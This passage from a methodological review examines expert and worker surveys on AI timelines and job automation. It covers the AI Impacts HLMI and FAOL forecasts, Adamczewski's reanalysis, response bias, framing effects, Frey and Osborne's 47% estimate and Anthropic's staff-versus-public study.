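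The published dates also depend on how researchers turn the answers into one forecast. In December 2024, Adamczewski published a reanalysis of the 2023 data. His main forecast reaches a 50% chance in 2073, 26 years later than the well-known date of 2047.

| Forecast from the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, published method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, published method as rerun by Adamczewski | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
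| HLMI and FAOL together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Almost all of the 26 years come from combining the answers about HLMI with those about FAOL. When Adamczewski applied his other changes but kept the two questions apart, the 50% years stayed very close to the published ones. His flexible curves and the rule for choosing the best-fitting curve make little difference.

He argues for combining the questions because they are about nearly the same thing, so neither date alone should be treated as the answer. He also thinks that people will repeat a single number whatever the researchers do, and that so far it has been the earlier one. He looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 preprint. Seven of them gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for HLMI, and one gave both.

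A combined date doesn't forecast any event that respondents were asked about. If they understood the two questions differently, 2073 mixes two forecasts and depends on the weight given to each. About 1,700 people answered the HLMI question and fewer than 800 answered the FAOL question. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight by drawing repeatedly from the FAOL answers. Using every answer once would have produced an earlier date. He says he is moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement.

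A post on the forum LessWrong presented his work under the title *Experts AI timelines are longer than you have been told*. The title is fair if one accepts the combined question. His figure for HLMI alone is about the same as the 2047 date, so his work does not show an error in that date.

#### Mean or median

Adamczewski's switch from the mean to the median mostly affects the early and late ends of the forecast. For every question he examined, the median gave a lower chance than the mean in the early years and a higher chance later. His combined forecast therefore takes only 55 years to rise from a 20% chance to an 80% chance, compared with 79 years for HLMI alone under the published method, even though his forecast includes the much later answers about FAOL.

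Neither the mean nor the median works well when opinion is split, as it is on FAOL. For the years from 2080 to 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who gave probabilities near zero and another who gave probabilities near 100%. The mean might then be 50%, which hardly anybody believes. The median falls in whichever cluster is slightly larger, so a few people changing their answers could move it from almost 0% to almost 100%.

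Averaging the respondents' years instead would not give a useful forecast. Among people asked for the number of years until an even chance of HLMI, the median answer was 20 and the mean was 1,310. For FAOL, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000, because a few people typed in enormous numbers.

Adamczewski also considered averaging the odds instead of the probabilities. Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose one person gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. The mean is 5.5%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%. The geometric mean of the odds (the square root of their product), converted back to a probability, falls from 3.2% to 1.0%, so it is more sensitive to the extreme answer.

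That may not be desirable, since people who give extreme answers may be overconfident. The method also fails on this survey because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of 0% can make the whole group's figure zero. To make the method's result match the ordinary mean, Adamczewski had to treat every answer below 10% as 10% and every answer above 90% as 90%. Using the mean is therefore roughly like limiting all answers to that range, which he thinks goes too far.

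#### Showing the disagreement

The shading that Adamczewski wants on charts shows how widely opinions differ, without changing any forecast date. In his combined forecast for 2048, a quarter of experts gave less than a 1% chance and a quarter gave more than 60%. For 2103, the middle half of answers ranged from 25% to 100%. Some of this spread, as he acknowledges, comes from people answering different questions in different formats, so it overstates how much they would disagree if they all saw the same wording.

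Respondents again seem to have underestimated how much they disagreed with one another. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher. Of these, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

For a short summary, Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the 50% year, 2073. He suggests saying that experts think it unlikely (20%) that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, but probable (80%) by 2103. Readers can then see that the experts are unsure, which they can't see from the 50% year alone.

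### Who answers, and who does not

The share of invited researchers who reply has fallen in every round, from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and then 10%. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer have different views from those who don't, which is called non-response bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential may be overrepresented, which would make the forecast dates too early.

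Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that a 15% response rate is typical or even high for this kind of survey. She cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. Her team writes to every author it can find an address for, pays those who take part and sends many reminders. In the 2023 invitation, it described the subject only as "the future of AI progress".

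In 2023, 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, and the average question was answered by 96% of those who saw it. People most often skipped the question about how many years it will take until machines can do an AI researcher's job, but 90% still answered it. Grace works out a worst case for the extinction questions, in which everyone who left early or skipped the question was among the least worried. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

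A much larger group never started the survey, and no similar calculation can put a limit on the bias their absence might cause. Suppose the 15% who replied give HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the other 85% would have given it 30%. The average for all authors would be 33%, but no one could tell that from the completed questionnaires.

In 2023 AI Impacts repeated its comparison of respondents with non-respondents, using public details about both groups. Women were about two-thirds as likely to reply as the average, but they made up only around a tenth of those invited, so this could not have changed the results much. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average. Those who did reply expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a full response would have made the forecast date slightly earlier. This goes against the worry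 that optimists were overrepresented, although the comparison did not measure non-respondents' opinions.

Grace applies a better test for the influence of opinions to the answers about risk. She leaves out everyone who had given even moderate thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are the people most likely to have joined because they care about the subject. The median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster stays at 5%, which is good evidence that worried researchers did not produce that figure. But this is no evidence that the 2047 date is free of a similar bias, because someone can be excited about fast progress, and take part for that reason, without having thought much about its effects on society.

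### Missing lab researchers

Payments and reminders can't bring in researchers who were never invited. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the 2024 survey think staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. These companies have been publishing less and less at the six venues the survey uses to find researchers to invite. Their researchers see new systems months before anybody else, so the survey probably has too few of the people who know most about the current state of the technology.

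If lab researchers expect faster progress than academics do, their absence makes the published dates too late. The evidence that they do is indirect. Portfolio notes that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs. But company heads have a reason to impress investors, and their staff may not share their views. Grace's FAQ compares respondents from industry with those from universities, but again on the chance of extinction, and both groups had medians of at least 5%. The same comparison for HLMI dates would be more useful here, although "industry" includes many companies far from the frontier.

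### Expertise in research and in forecasting

A different complaint is that the respondents know how to do AI research but have no particular skill in predicting its future. In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, one commenter doubted that so many people could all be experts. Another replied that the survey was meant for people who publish in machine learning, and that calling them experts did not imply special knowledge of risk.

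In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace largely accepts the complaint. She sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and advises treating them as rough estimates. But she argues that governments have to guess about the future of AI anyway when they decide how strictly to regulate it, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever makes the decision. Her argument is a reason to survey researchers, but not to rely on the difference between 2042 and 2047.

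In Todd's comparison, superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, so it is not clear that skill in forecasting would have helped. But the comparison covers only eighteen months, and the experts' advantage may not extend to forecasts about the 2040s.

### Surveys of attitudes and a poll with dates

O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in a study that circulated in 2025 and was published in March 2026. They asked about attitudes, whereas AI Impacts asks for predictions. Portfolio reports that only 3% of their respondents named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This result gives no date to compare with 2042. Both surveys could be right about the same people, since a researcher might give HLMI an even chance by 2035 and still worry most about fake videos.

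O'Donovan and colleagues had the larger sample, but according to AI Impacts, only 4% of the people they contacted replied. Grace also criticises how they chose whom to contact, which she finds hard to follow, and says that they apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She is hardly neutral about a rival survey, but she is right that more respondents would not correct for a skewed selection of people.

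A newer survey does contain dates. Sandle (2026) reported in November, in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. The survey appears to be a poll of 103 researchers that the news site Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French account of that poll, reports that nearly 40% favoured slowing down and another 15.7% favoured a temporary halt, which together make up the same majority.

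Cybernews asked people to choose the period in which they expected artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian account of the survey, reports that 22.3% said such a system already exists, 24.3% expected one within two years, 19.4% expected one in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. In total, 46.6% put its arrival in 2028 or earlier and 66% in 2031 or earlier, so the median answer was three to five years.

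Those dates are more than ten years earlier than the AI Impacts date of 2042, but they do not show that opinion has moved by that much since 2024. The Cybernews definition leaves out physical work and sets no limit on cost. Its percentages are shares of respondents, so 66% choosing a date up to 2031 is not the same as a 66% chance by 2031. With only 103 respondents, the 46.6% could easily be off by ten percentage points, even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random.

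## Why all tasks and all jobs get dates decades apart

In the 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated an even chance that machines would beat human workers at every task (HLMI) within 24 years, and an even chance that every occupation would be automatable (FAOL) within 93 years. The two estimates have been more than 50 years apart in every round of the survey.

The two dates also seem to be in the wrong order. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can teach a class, plan lessons and calm a worried parent, so they can do a teacher's job. The same reasoning applies to every other occupation, so HLMI appears to guarantee FAOL. FAOL could also come before HLMI, because some tasks aren't part of any job. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI, but the averaged forecasts reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and only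 in 2037 for FAOL.

This reasoning assumes that a job is only a set of tasks. A nurse on a night shift also has to decide which of five patients to see first. A hospital might find a cheaper machine for each thing a nurse does and still pay more for 20 machines than for one nurse. But "run the ward until morning" is a task too, and HLMI covers every task. Automating all tasks and automating all jobs are therefore separate events only to someone who thinks of tasks as small and well defined.

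Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, argues that the contrast makes no sense. If machines would be doing AI research better and more cheaply than people from 2047, he can't see the world staying normal for another two generations. He would mostly rely on the 2047 date and ignore 2116, except to compare it with other answers to similarly worded questions. His argument is good against anyone who holds both views, but each respondent was randomly assigned only one of the two questions, so each may have been consistent. The random assignment also makes it very unlikely that the gap comes from differences between the two groups.

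### How the two sets of questions differ

The 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published and reused almost unchanged in 2023, shows several differences besides the words "task" and "occupation".

| | HLMI questions | FAOL questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers used in 2023 | 1,714 | 774 |
| Stated assumption | Science continues without major disruption | None |
| Questions just before (2022 order) | None | Dates for truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher, then for a job likely to be among the last |
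| What machines must be like | They can do the work | Someone could build them to do the work |
| "Feasibility, not adoption" | In the definition | Before the four occupations, with a reminder at the last job |
| Years in the fixed-years format | 10, 20 and 40 | 10, 20 and 50 |

(Grace and colleagues kept the 40, a mistake from an earlier round, for consistency.) Taken literally, a requirement that somebody could build the machines is easier to meet than a requirement that the machines exist, so this difference should have made the FAOL dates earlier.

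The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. People asked for years gave median waits of 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Adamczewski reports that the gap is just as clear among people asked for probabilities, whose median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The exact figure of 93 years is less certain because the fixed-years format stopped at 50 years, when the median chance of FAOL was still only 10%. The dates when most of these people would reach 50% are therefore extrapolations from the fitted curves.

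People who think FAOL is impossible don't seem to explain the gap either. Grace and colleagues replaced the answer "never" with 100 million years. Three such answers among the 390 or so people asked for years would be enough to produce the mean of about 784,000 years for FAOL, so that mean probably comes from a few people who wrote "never" rather than from anyone entering a huge number. Some doubters may be among the people asked in the other format, where at least 15% gave FAOL no chance within 50 years.

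### Testing the explanations

Only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Those asked about FAOL could allow for war or collapse, which would make their dates later. But the risk would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. In the fixed-years format, the mean chance within ten years was 18.3% for HLMI and 6.0% for FAOL. If disruption alone accounted for the difference, respondents would have to see a 67% chance that it would stop machines from getting there within ten years (18.3% × 0.33 = 6.0%). The 20-year figures, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply a 65% chance. A risk of war or collapse should build up over time, so it should have lowered the 20-year figure by a larger proportion than the ten-year one, not a slightly smaller one.

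A more promising explanation is that the FAOL questions made people think of the hardest case first. The date for all occupations is the date for the last one, and respondents had just named a job likely to be among the last and estimated when machines could do it. People asked about "every task" may have pictured a general level of ability instead. The difference can be large. If someone gives each of five difficult jobs an independent 50% chance of being automatable by 2050, the chance that all five will be is only about 3%.

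Some of the changes between 2022 and 2023 fit this explanation. Among respondents asked to answer in years, the average wait for a 50% chance (leaving out extreme answers) fell by 38 years for FAOL and by 32 for the last job, which respondents had named themselves, but by only 12 for HLMI. The FAOL answers may therefore follow the answers about the last job. This evidence is weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the fall of 32 years runs from about 5 to 59, and the dates for FAOL and the last job should move together anyway.

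The job that respondents name as the last to be automated can't be the whole explanation, because the gap appears before they are asked to name one. In 2023, respondents as a group gave later 50% years for surgeons and AI researchers than for HLMI, which means they expected machines to do every task better than human workers before machines could do an AI researcher's job.

Perhaps respondents ignored the instruction about feasibility and pictured employers replacing everyone. "Full automation of labor" sounds like a description of society, and in the fixed-years version respondents estimate how likely it is that this "will happen". Mowshowitz suggests people may have expected humans to bar AI from fully taking over at least one job. But if respondents thought this way throughout, they should also have given late dates for truck drivers and shop assistants, since laws and slow employers affect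 those jobs too. The group's dates for a 50% chance were around the mid-2030s or earlier for both. Respondents may still have followed the instruction for single jobs and forgotten it when they reached the question about all labor.

Grace and colleagues also mention in their preprint that people may include physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The jobs respondents listed among the last AI will do give this explanation little support. The largest category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56 and management with 49. If physical work were the main obstacle, plumbers and electricians should have been near the top, but respondents seem to have thought mostly of work like their own.

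Respondents may also have understood an occupation as more than a set of tasks. One task in the 2023 survey was to take a research question in machine learning, carry out a study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, without further human help. As a group, respondents expected this before HLMI, but they expected the occupation of AI researcher to be automated after HLMI. That is reasonable if the job also includes choosing the question, supervising students and judging which results to trust. These are tasks too, but people who read "every task" may have thought only of tasks with a clear beginning and end.

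This broader reading of "occupation", together with the effect of thinking about particular difficult jobs, fits the evidence best, though the evidence can't show how much each contributes. Grace and colleagues say they "do not know what accounts for this gap". They call it a framing effect if the two questions refer to the same event, but that doesn't explain which part of the wording causes it.

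### A wording test that could settle it

The existing survey can't separate the explanations because the two sets of questions differ in several ways. A better test would vary each feature separately. Some people would give a date for all tasks and others for all occupations. Within each group, a random half would first name the hardest task or occupation and give a date for it. A separately chosen random half would see the assumption that science continues without disruption. Another separately chosen half would give separate dates for when machines could do the work and when employers will use them.

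| If the gap comes mainly from | The test should show |
|---|---|
| Naming the hardest case | Later dates after naming it, for tasks as well as occupations |
| The assumption about science | Later dates without the assumption, for both |
| Picturing adoption | A smaller gap when people also date adoption |
| The meaning of "occupation" | Much the same gap in every version |

Four changes, each either made or not, give 16 versions. The 2,488 people who gave dates for HLMI or FAOL in 2023 would have been enough for about 155 per version. Each change could still be tested on the whole sample by comparing the half who saw it with the half who didn't. No published test of this kind seems to exist.

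AI Impacts tests its questions on volunteers who say aloud what they think each one means, according to its methodology FAQ. This can reveal a misreading but not how many years it adds to a forecast. The 2022 questionnaire also had a box where respondents could comment on how they had interpreted each question. Counting the comments that mention laws, robots or employers would be an easy first step.

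### Asking for a year or for a chance

The survey's other large framing effect comes from its two question formats. In 2023, answers to the fixed-years questions put an even chance of HLMI 34 years away, while answers to the fixed-probabilities questions put it 17 years away.

Respondents who were asked for years gave median answers of five years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. A gamma curve that reaches 50% at 20 years fits these answers closely. If a respondent with these views had been asked for probabilities instead, they would have had to give the answers in the middle column of this table to be consistent.

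| Years from the survey | Chance on this respondent's curve | Median answer from people asked for chances |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |

The people who were asked for probabilities gave much lower ones than the curve shows. Their median answer did not reach 50% until 40 years, whereas the curve reaches it at 20.

Adamczewski shows that the effect also appears in questions about a single job, retail salesperson, and not only in those about all human work. When people were asked how likely it was that machines could do the job by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among people asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. The median answer to the first question would therefore be unusually late as an answer to the second.

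Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this bias. While preparing and running the 2016 survey, AI Impacts (2017) found the same pattern among AI experts and among workers on Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. AI Impacts knew of no other examples of the bias. One possible reason for it is that asking for the year of a 90% chance suggests that such a year exists. Anyone who doubts that has to reject the question by writing "never", while someone asked for probabilities can write three low numbers. People may also avoid answering with very large numbers of years.

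AI Impacts gives each person one format throughout, to avoid confusion. The two formats had nearly equal weight in the 2023 forecast for HLMI, since 875 people were asked for years and 837 for probabilities. Their combined curve reaches 50% after 24 years. Adamczewski points out that the answers can be combined only as whole curves, because one group gives years and the other gives probabilities. Averaging helps if one format makes people too optimistic and the other makes them too pessimistic. If one format is accurate, averaging moves the forecast away from the right answer by seven or ten years, depending on which format that is.

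### Extrapolating from past progress

The survey's third way to estimate when human-level AI will arrive uses respondents' reports of past progress instead of predicted dates. Respondents say which area of AI they have worked in longest, for how long, and how much of the distance to human-level ability the area has covered in that time. An area that has covered a quarter of the distance in five years would, at the same speed, need 15 more years to cover the rest.

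The median projection in 2023 was 19 years. Grace and colleagues present this as the time remaining, but the formula they print (time divided by fraction of progress) gives the whole period from the start of a person's work in the area. If they didn't subtract the years already worked, the remaining time would be shorter by about five years, the median time respondents had worked in the area.

The method also assumes steady progress, but 60% of those asked said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half. If progress keeps accelerating, the estimate of 19 years is also too long for this reason.

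Grace and colleagues note that respondents' median projection for their own areas, 19 years, is close to the 24-year forecast for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. This supports the earlier date less than it seems to. Respondents were projecting when machines would reach "roughly human level abilities" at the tasks studied in one area, without having to be cheaper. Half of the respondents also expected their own area to take at least 19 years, and both HLMI and FAOL require machines to master the most difficult work as well. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that no particular share of areas corresponds to human-level AI in general. Some areas, such as speech recognition, are sets of tasks, while others, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), are methods, and human-level AI might arrive without most of those methods.

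### How much weight the dates can bear

If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, 24 years and 93 years can't both be good measures of when researchers expect it. Even if the best measure were between them, at about 47 years, each published figure would be off by a factor of two. Surveying more people with the same questions would not reduce this error.

Grace and colleagues treat these differences as evidence that the forecasts are inaccurate. They cite an extreme case from a study by Karger and colleagues, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. AI experts, who are trained to work with numbers, may be less affected by how a question is asked.

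Changes in the dates between survey rounds are more trustworthy than the dates themselves. If a question makes answers too early or too late by a similar proportion in each round, a shift between rounds still shows that opinion has moved. Both the HLMI and FAOL dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and that shift is therefore better evidence about researchers' views than the dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

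The early part of the forecasts also depends less on the wording, at least when measured in years. The 50% years for HLMI and FAOL are 69 years apart, but the 10% years are only ten apart. The averaged answers to both questions give at least a 10% chance by the late 2030s, so a decision that depends only on that threshold would be the same under either.

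## Surveys that score occupations or shares of work

An estimate of when machines will be able to do all human work gives a bookkeeper little idea of her own job's future, and the AI Impacts surveys ask about only four occupations by name. Other researchers have scored hundreds of occupations by how easily machines could take them over, or asked what share of people's work machines could do. Both methods produce percentages, which readers can easily mistake for forecasts of unemployment.

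### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known of these percentages comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation.

They first brought a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers together in Oxford. The group went through occupations in O*NET, a database of the skills and activities that each US occupation involves, and picked 70 for which they felt confident about whether machines could do the whole job. They labelled 37 as automatable and 33 as not.

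Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on the 70 labels, using nine features of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion the work takes. The features reflected what machines were bad at in 2013: handling objects in awkward surroundings, creative work and dealing with people. The model estimated the probability that each of 702 occupations was automatable. Frey and Osborne classed every occupation with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these occupations made up 47% of US employment.

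Suppose a country's workforce consists of 4 million clerks with a risk score of 0.9, 3 million drivers with 0.6 and 3 million nurses with 0.1. If researchers count scores above 0.7 as high risk, only the clerks qualify, so 40% of employment is at high risk. The figure would still be 40% if the clerks scored 0.71, but it would be zero if they scored 0.69. The percentage depends on the cutoff researchers choose, and it treats everyone in an occupation alike.

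A score of 0.9 means that the occupation closely resembles those that the Oxford group labelled automatable. It doesn't mean that nine in ten clerks will lose their jobs or that machines can do 90% of a clerk's tasks. It also doesn't indicate when automation will happen, because the group gave only yes-or-no labels, based on the most advanced equipment of the day.

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk occupations could be automatable over an unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two, and suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline. The order this gives does not always match other surveys. Retail salespeople scored higher (0.92) than drivers of heavy trucks (0.79), but the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2016 expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers first.

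#### How accurate the model was

The AI researcher Toby Walsh reports in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that, when checked against its own labels, the model found 81% of the occupations labelled automatable, and 94% of the occupations it picked out had that label. With 37 occupations labelled automatable and 33 labelled not automatable, these percentages work out to 30 of the 37 found and two of the 33 picked out by mistake.

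These figures measure agreement with a few people at a workshop. Walsh points out that nobody has a list of truly automatable occupations to check the other 632 scores against. If the workshop was too optimistic about machines, the model's scores will be too. The same approach has since produced larger figures for other countries, including 77% of employment in China and 69% in India.

#### What the authors said later

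The 2013 paper did not estimate how many jobs would disappear, since that also depends on wages, regulation and how people react to the machines. Many readers still took the 47% as a prediction of mass unemployment. In *Automation and the future of work* (2018), Frey and Osborne replied that they had estimated how exposed existing jobs were to new technology, not how fast employers would automate them. That is true of the 47%, but their remarks about "a decade or two" and a rough timeline had made the misreading easier.

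### Jobs with the same title and different tasks

Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people with the same job title do different things. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), they used an international survey in which individual workers describe what they do. Only 4% of American retail salespeople, for example, did their jobs with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate, whereas Frey and Osborne had put all retail salespeople at high risk.

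Arntz and colleagues estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with the tasks that workers reported, then used that estimate to score each worker individually. Only 9% of American workers scored above Frey and Osborne's threshold of 0.7, and the average across 21 countries was also 9%.

Much of the fall from 47% to 9% comes from applying a threshold to scores that are closer together. The fall doesn't reflect a more cautious view of what machines can do, because both studies rely on the labels from the Oxford workshop. Suppose half of all workers are in an occupation with a score of 0.9 and half are in one with a score of 0.1. The average is 0.5, and half the workers are at high risk. If the workers' individual scores are instead 0.6 and 0.4, because most people in both occupations do a mix of tasks that are easy and difficult to automate, the average is still 0.5 but nobody is at high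 risk.

The lower figure is therefore a better estimate of how many people have jobs made up almost entirely of automatable tasks. It is a poor guide to how many people's work will change, since machines could still take over a large part of the workday of someone with a score of 0.6. It does not mean that 9% of workers will lose their jobs, because Arntz and colleagues also left out whether employers would buy the machines and what new work might appear.

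### The same occupations judged by larger groups

In January and February 2017, Walsh tested the labels by asking three groups which of the 70 occupations were at risk of automation in the next two decades. The groups were AI experts, robotics experts and readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. He also asked them when the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, using Müller and Bostrom's definition, which is easier to meet than the one in the AI Impacts surveys.

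| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Website readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who judged the occupations | 101 | 200 | 473 |
| Mean number at risk, out of 70 | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| Median number at risk | 29 | 33 | 37 |
| Median 10% year for HLMI | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| Median 50% year for HLMI | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| Median 90% year for HLMI | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

The small difference between the two groups of experts could be due to chance, but both groups judged clearly fewer occupations to be at risk than the readers did. They also judged fewer to be at risk than the Oxford workshop, which had labelled 37. If the share of employment at high risk fell in proportion to the number of labels, the robotics experts' 29 would turn Frey and Osborne's 47% into about 37%. (The real change could be larger or smaller, because it would depend on which labels changed and how many people work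 in similar occupations.)

The readers' median was 37, the same as the workshop's, but they may not have reached it independently. They found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten top poker players, and the article discussed Frey and Osborne's study before inviting them to take part. They were also not typical of the public, since 85% had a degree and 40% reported an income of at least $100,000. Walsh concludes that the public may need to lower its expectations, but his survey is weak evidence of what the public expected.

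People who gave a later date for HLMI typically judged fewer occupations to be at risk, and Walsh attributes the experts' caution about jobs to their later dates. The link shows that respondents were fairly consistent, but not that they worked out one answer from the other. Someone who is generally impressed by AI will tend to give an early date and tick many occupations without connecting the two.

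The last options in Walsh's survey were 2100, "after 2100" and "never", so nobody could have chosen the medians of 2109 and 2118, which must depend on the year he assigned to "after 2100". His AI experts' 50% year of 2061 matches the one from the 2016 AI Impacts survey, even though that survey used a harder definition. The two surveys combined answers differently, which may have hidden a real difference, or the experts may have had much the same date in mind whatever the definition.

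### Asking what share of tasks machines could do

Yes-or-no labels can't describe a job that machines could partly do. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, avoided this by asking about tasks. They surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the unique tasks that people currently do for pay. In their example, AI might do half of a lawyer's tasks but could not replace her.

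The median respondent thought AI could already do 21.5% of these tasks, and expected it to be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of human tasks as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of reaching these levels within ten, 25 and 50 years respectively, or by about 2028, 2043 and 2068.

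Respondents therefore expected the step from 90% to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. This supports one explanation for why other experts gave late dates for the automation of all jobs, which is that the most difficult work determines when "all" is reached. Forecasts for shares of work show both this slow last part and the progress expected before it, which a single date for all work cannot show.

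The two questions gave somewhat different answers. If the share rises steadily from 40% after five years to 60% after ten, it passes 50% after seven and a half years, but the median answer to the direct question about 50% was ten years. Individual answers to the first question also ranged from 0% to 100%, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that question had minimal value as a numerical forecast. One reason may be that people counted tasks differently. A task a nurse does once a year and one she does every hour each count as one unique task, so AI could do 90% of her tasks and still leave most of her working day unchanged.

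The 50% year for 90% of tasks, 2043, is also much earlier than the 2060 from a very similar question in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which asked about more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only for years at fixed probabilities, the format that tends to give earlier dates. More than a quarter of their respondents also came from a conference on human-level AI, and those people gave considerably earlier dates than the rest. In a regression that holds job, region and gender fixed, they expected to wait roughly half as long for AI to do 90% of tasks, assuming the regression uses natural logarithms.

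#### Housework

Most surveys of this kind leave out unpaid work, although it takes up a large part of many people's day. For *The future(s) of unpaid work* (2023), Ekaterina Hertog and colleagues asked 65 AI experts, 29 in the UK and 36 in Japan, how much of the time people spend on each of 17 household tasks could be automated within five and ten years.

The experts' average estimate for ten years ahead was 39% of the time spent on these tasks. The estimate was highest for grocery shopping, at 59%, and lowest for physical childcare, at 21%. A share of time is easier to interpret than a number of tasks. For someone who spends five hours a week on grocery shopping, 59% is about three hours.

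Male experts in Japan were notably more pessimistic about automating housework than the other experts. Hertog and colleagues relate this to how unequally Japanese couples divide the chores. The survey included only 65 people, so the difference may not be reliable, but it raises a problem for every survey in this section. Judging whether a machine could do a task requires knowing what the task involves as well as what machines can do, and AI experts have no special knowledge of childcare or nursing.

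### Anthropic's staff and American workers

A survey can instead ask workers about their own jobs, which they know better than any expert. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) did this in *The AI expectations gap* for Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026, and Anthropic asked 1,334 of its own staff mostly the same questions. More than half of the staff thought AI could do at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with only 5% of US workers. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that, on average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their work, while US workers expected 28%.

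The two groups do very different jobs, but this explains only part of the 47-point gap between them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian account of the study, Americans in computing, engineering and science expected 33%. Those among them who regularly use AI expected 40%, which still leaves a 35-point gap between people in broadly similar occupations.

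The groups don't disagree much about the present either. About a quarter of each thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a skilled professional. Their forecasts differ because staff expect much faster progress. Nine in ten staff thought AI would be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of Americans. TecnoAndroid argues that if better access to AI explained the gap, staff should also rate today's systems more highly. That is a fair point, but staff who have watched several models develop inside the company may have a different idea of how quickly they improve. People who expect fast progress are also more likely to want to work there.

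Park's (2026) Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, describes some differences in method. The American respondents had signed up to an online panel, so the sample leaves out people who don't use the internet, and weighting by age, education and income can't fully correct for this. They could answer "don't know", while staff could only skip a question. Between 12% and 21% chose "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left these answers out of the percentages. Including them would lower results such as the 39% of Americans who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. If a fifth of those asked had said they didn't know, 31% of the whole group would have said yes.

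#### Anthropic's interest in the answers

Anthropic has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will soon do most office work, because it sells AI to do that work. Its staff may have a personal interest too. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Wall Street Is Wrong About Anthropic*, a commentary on the company's stock-market listing at a $1.5 trillion valuation, describes thousands of employees becoming millionaires, but its writer assumes they mean what they say. Employees can be sincere and still be wrong, and they have few reasons to doubt the belief when their colleagues share it.

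Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist and a co-author of the study, gives a different reason for paying attention to the staff. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese news report, quotes him as saying that Anthropic is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so changes there may show what other employers can expect. His argument is plausible for software companies but much weaker for care homes and building sites, where the staff's experience of writing code with AI is a poor guide to the work.

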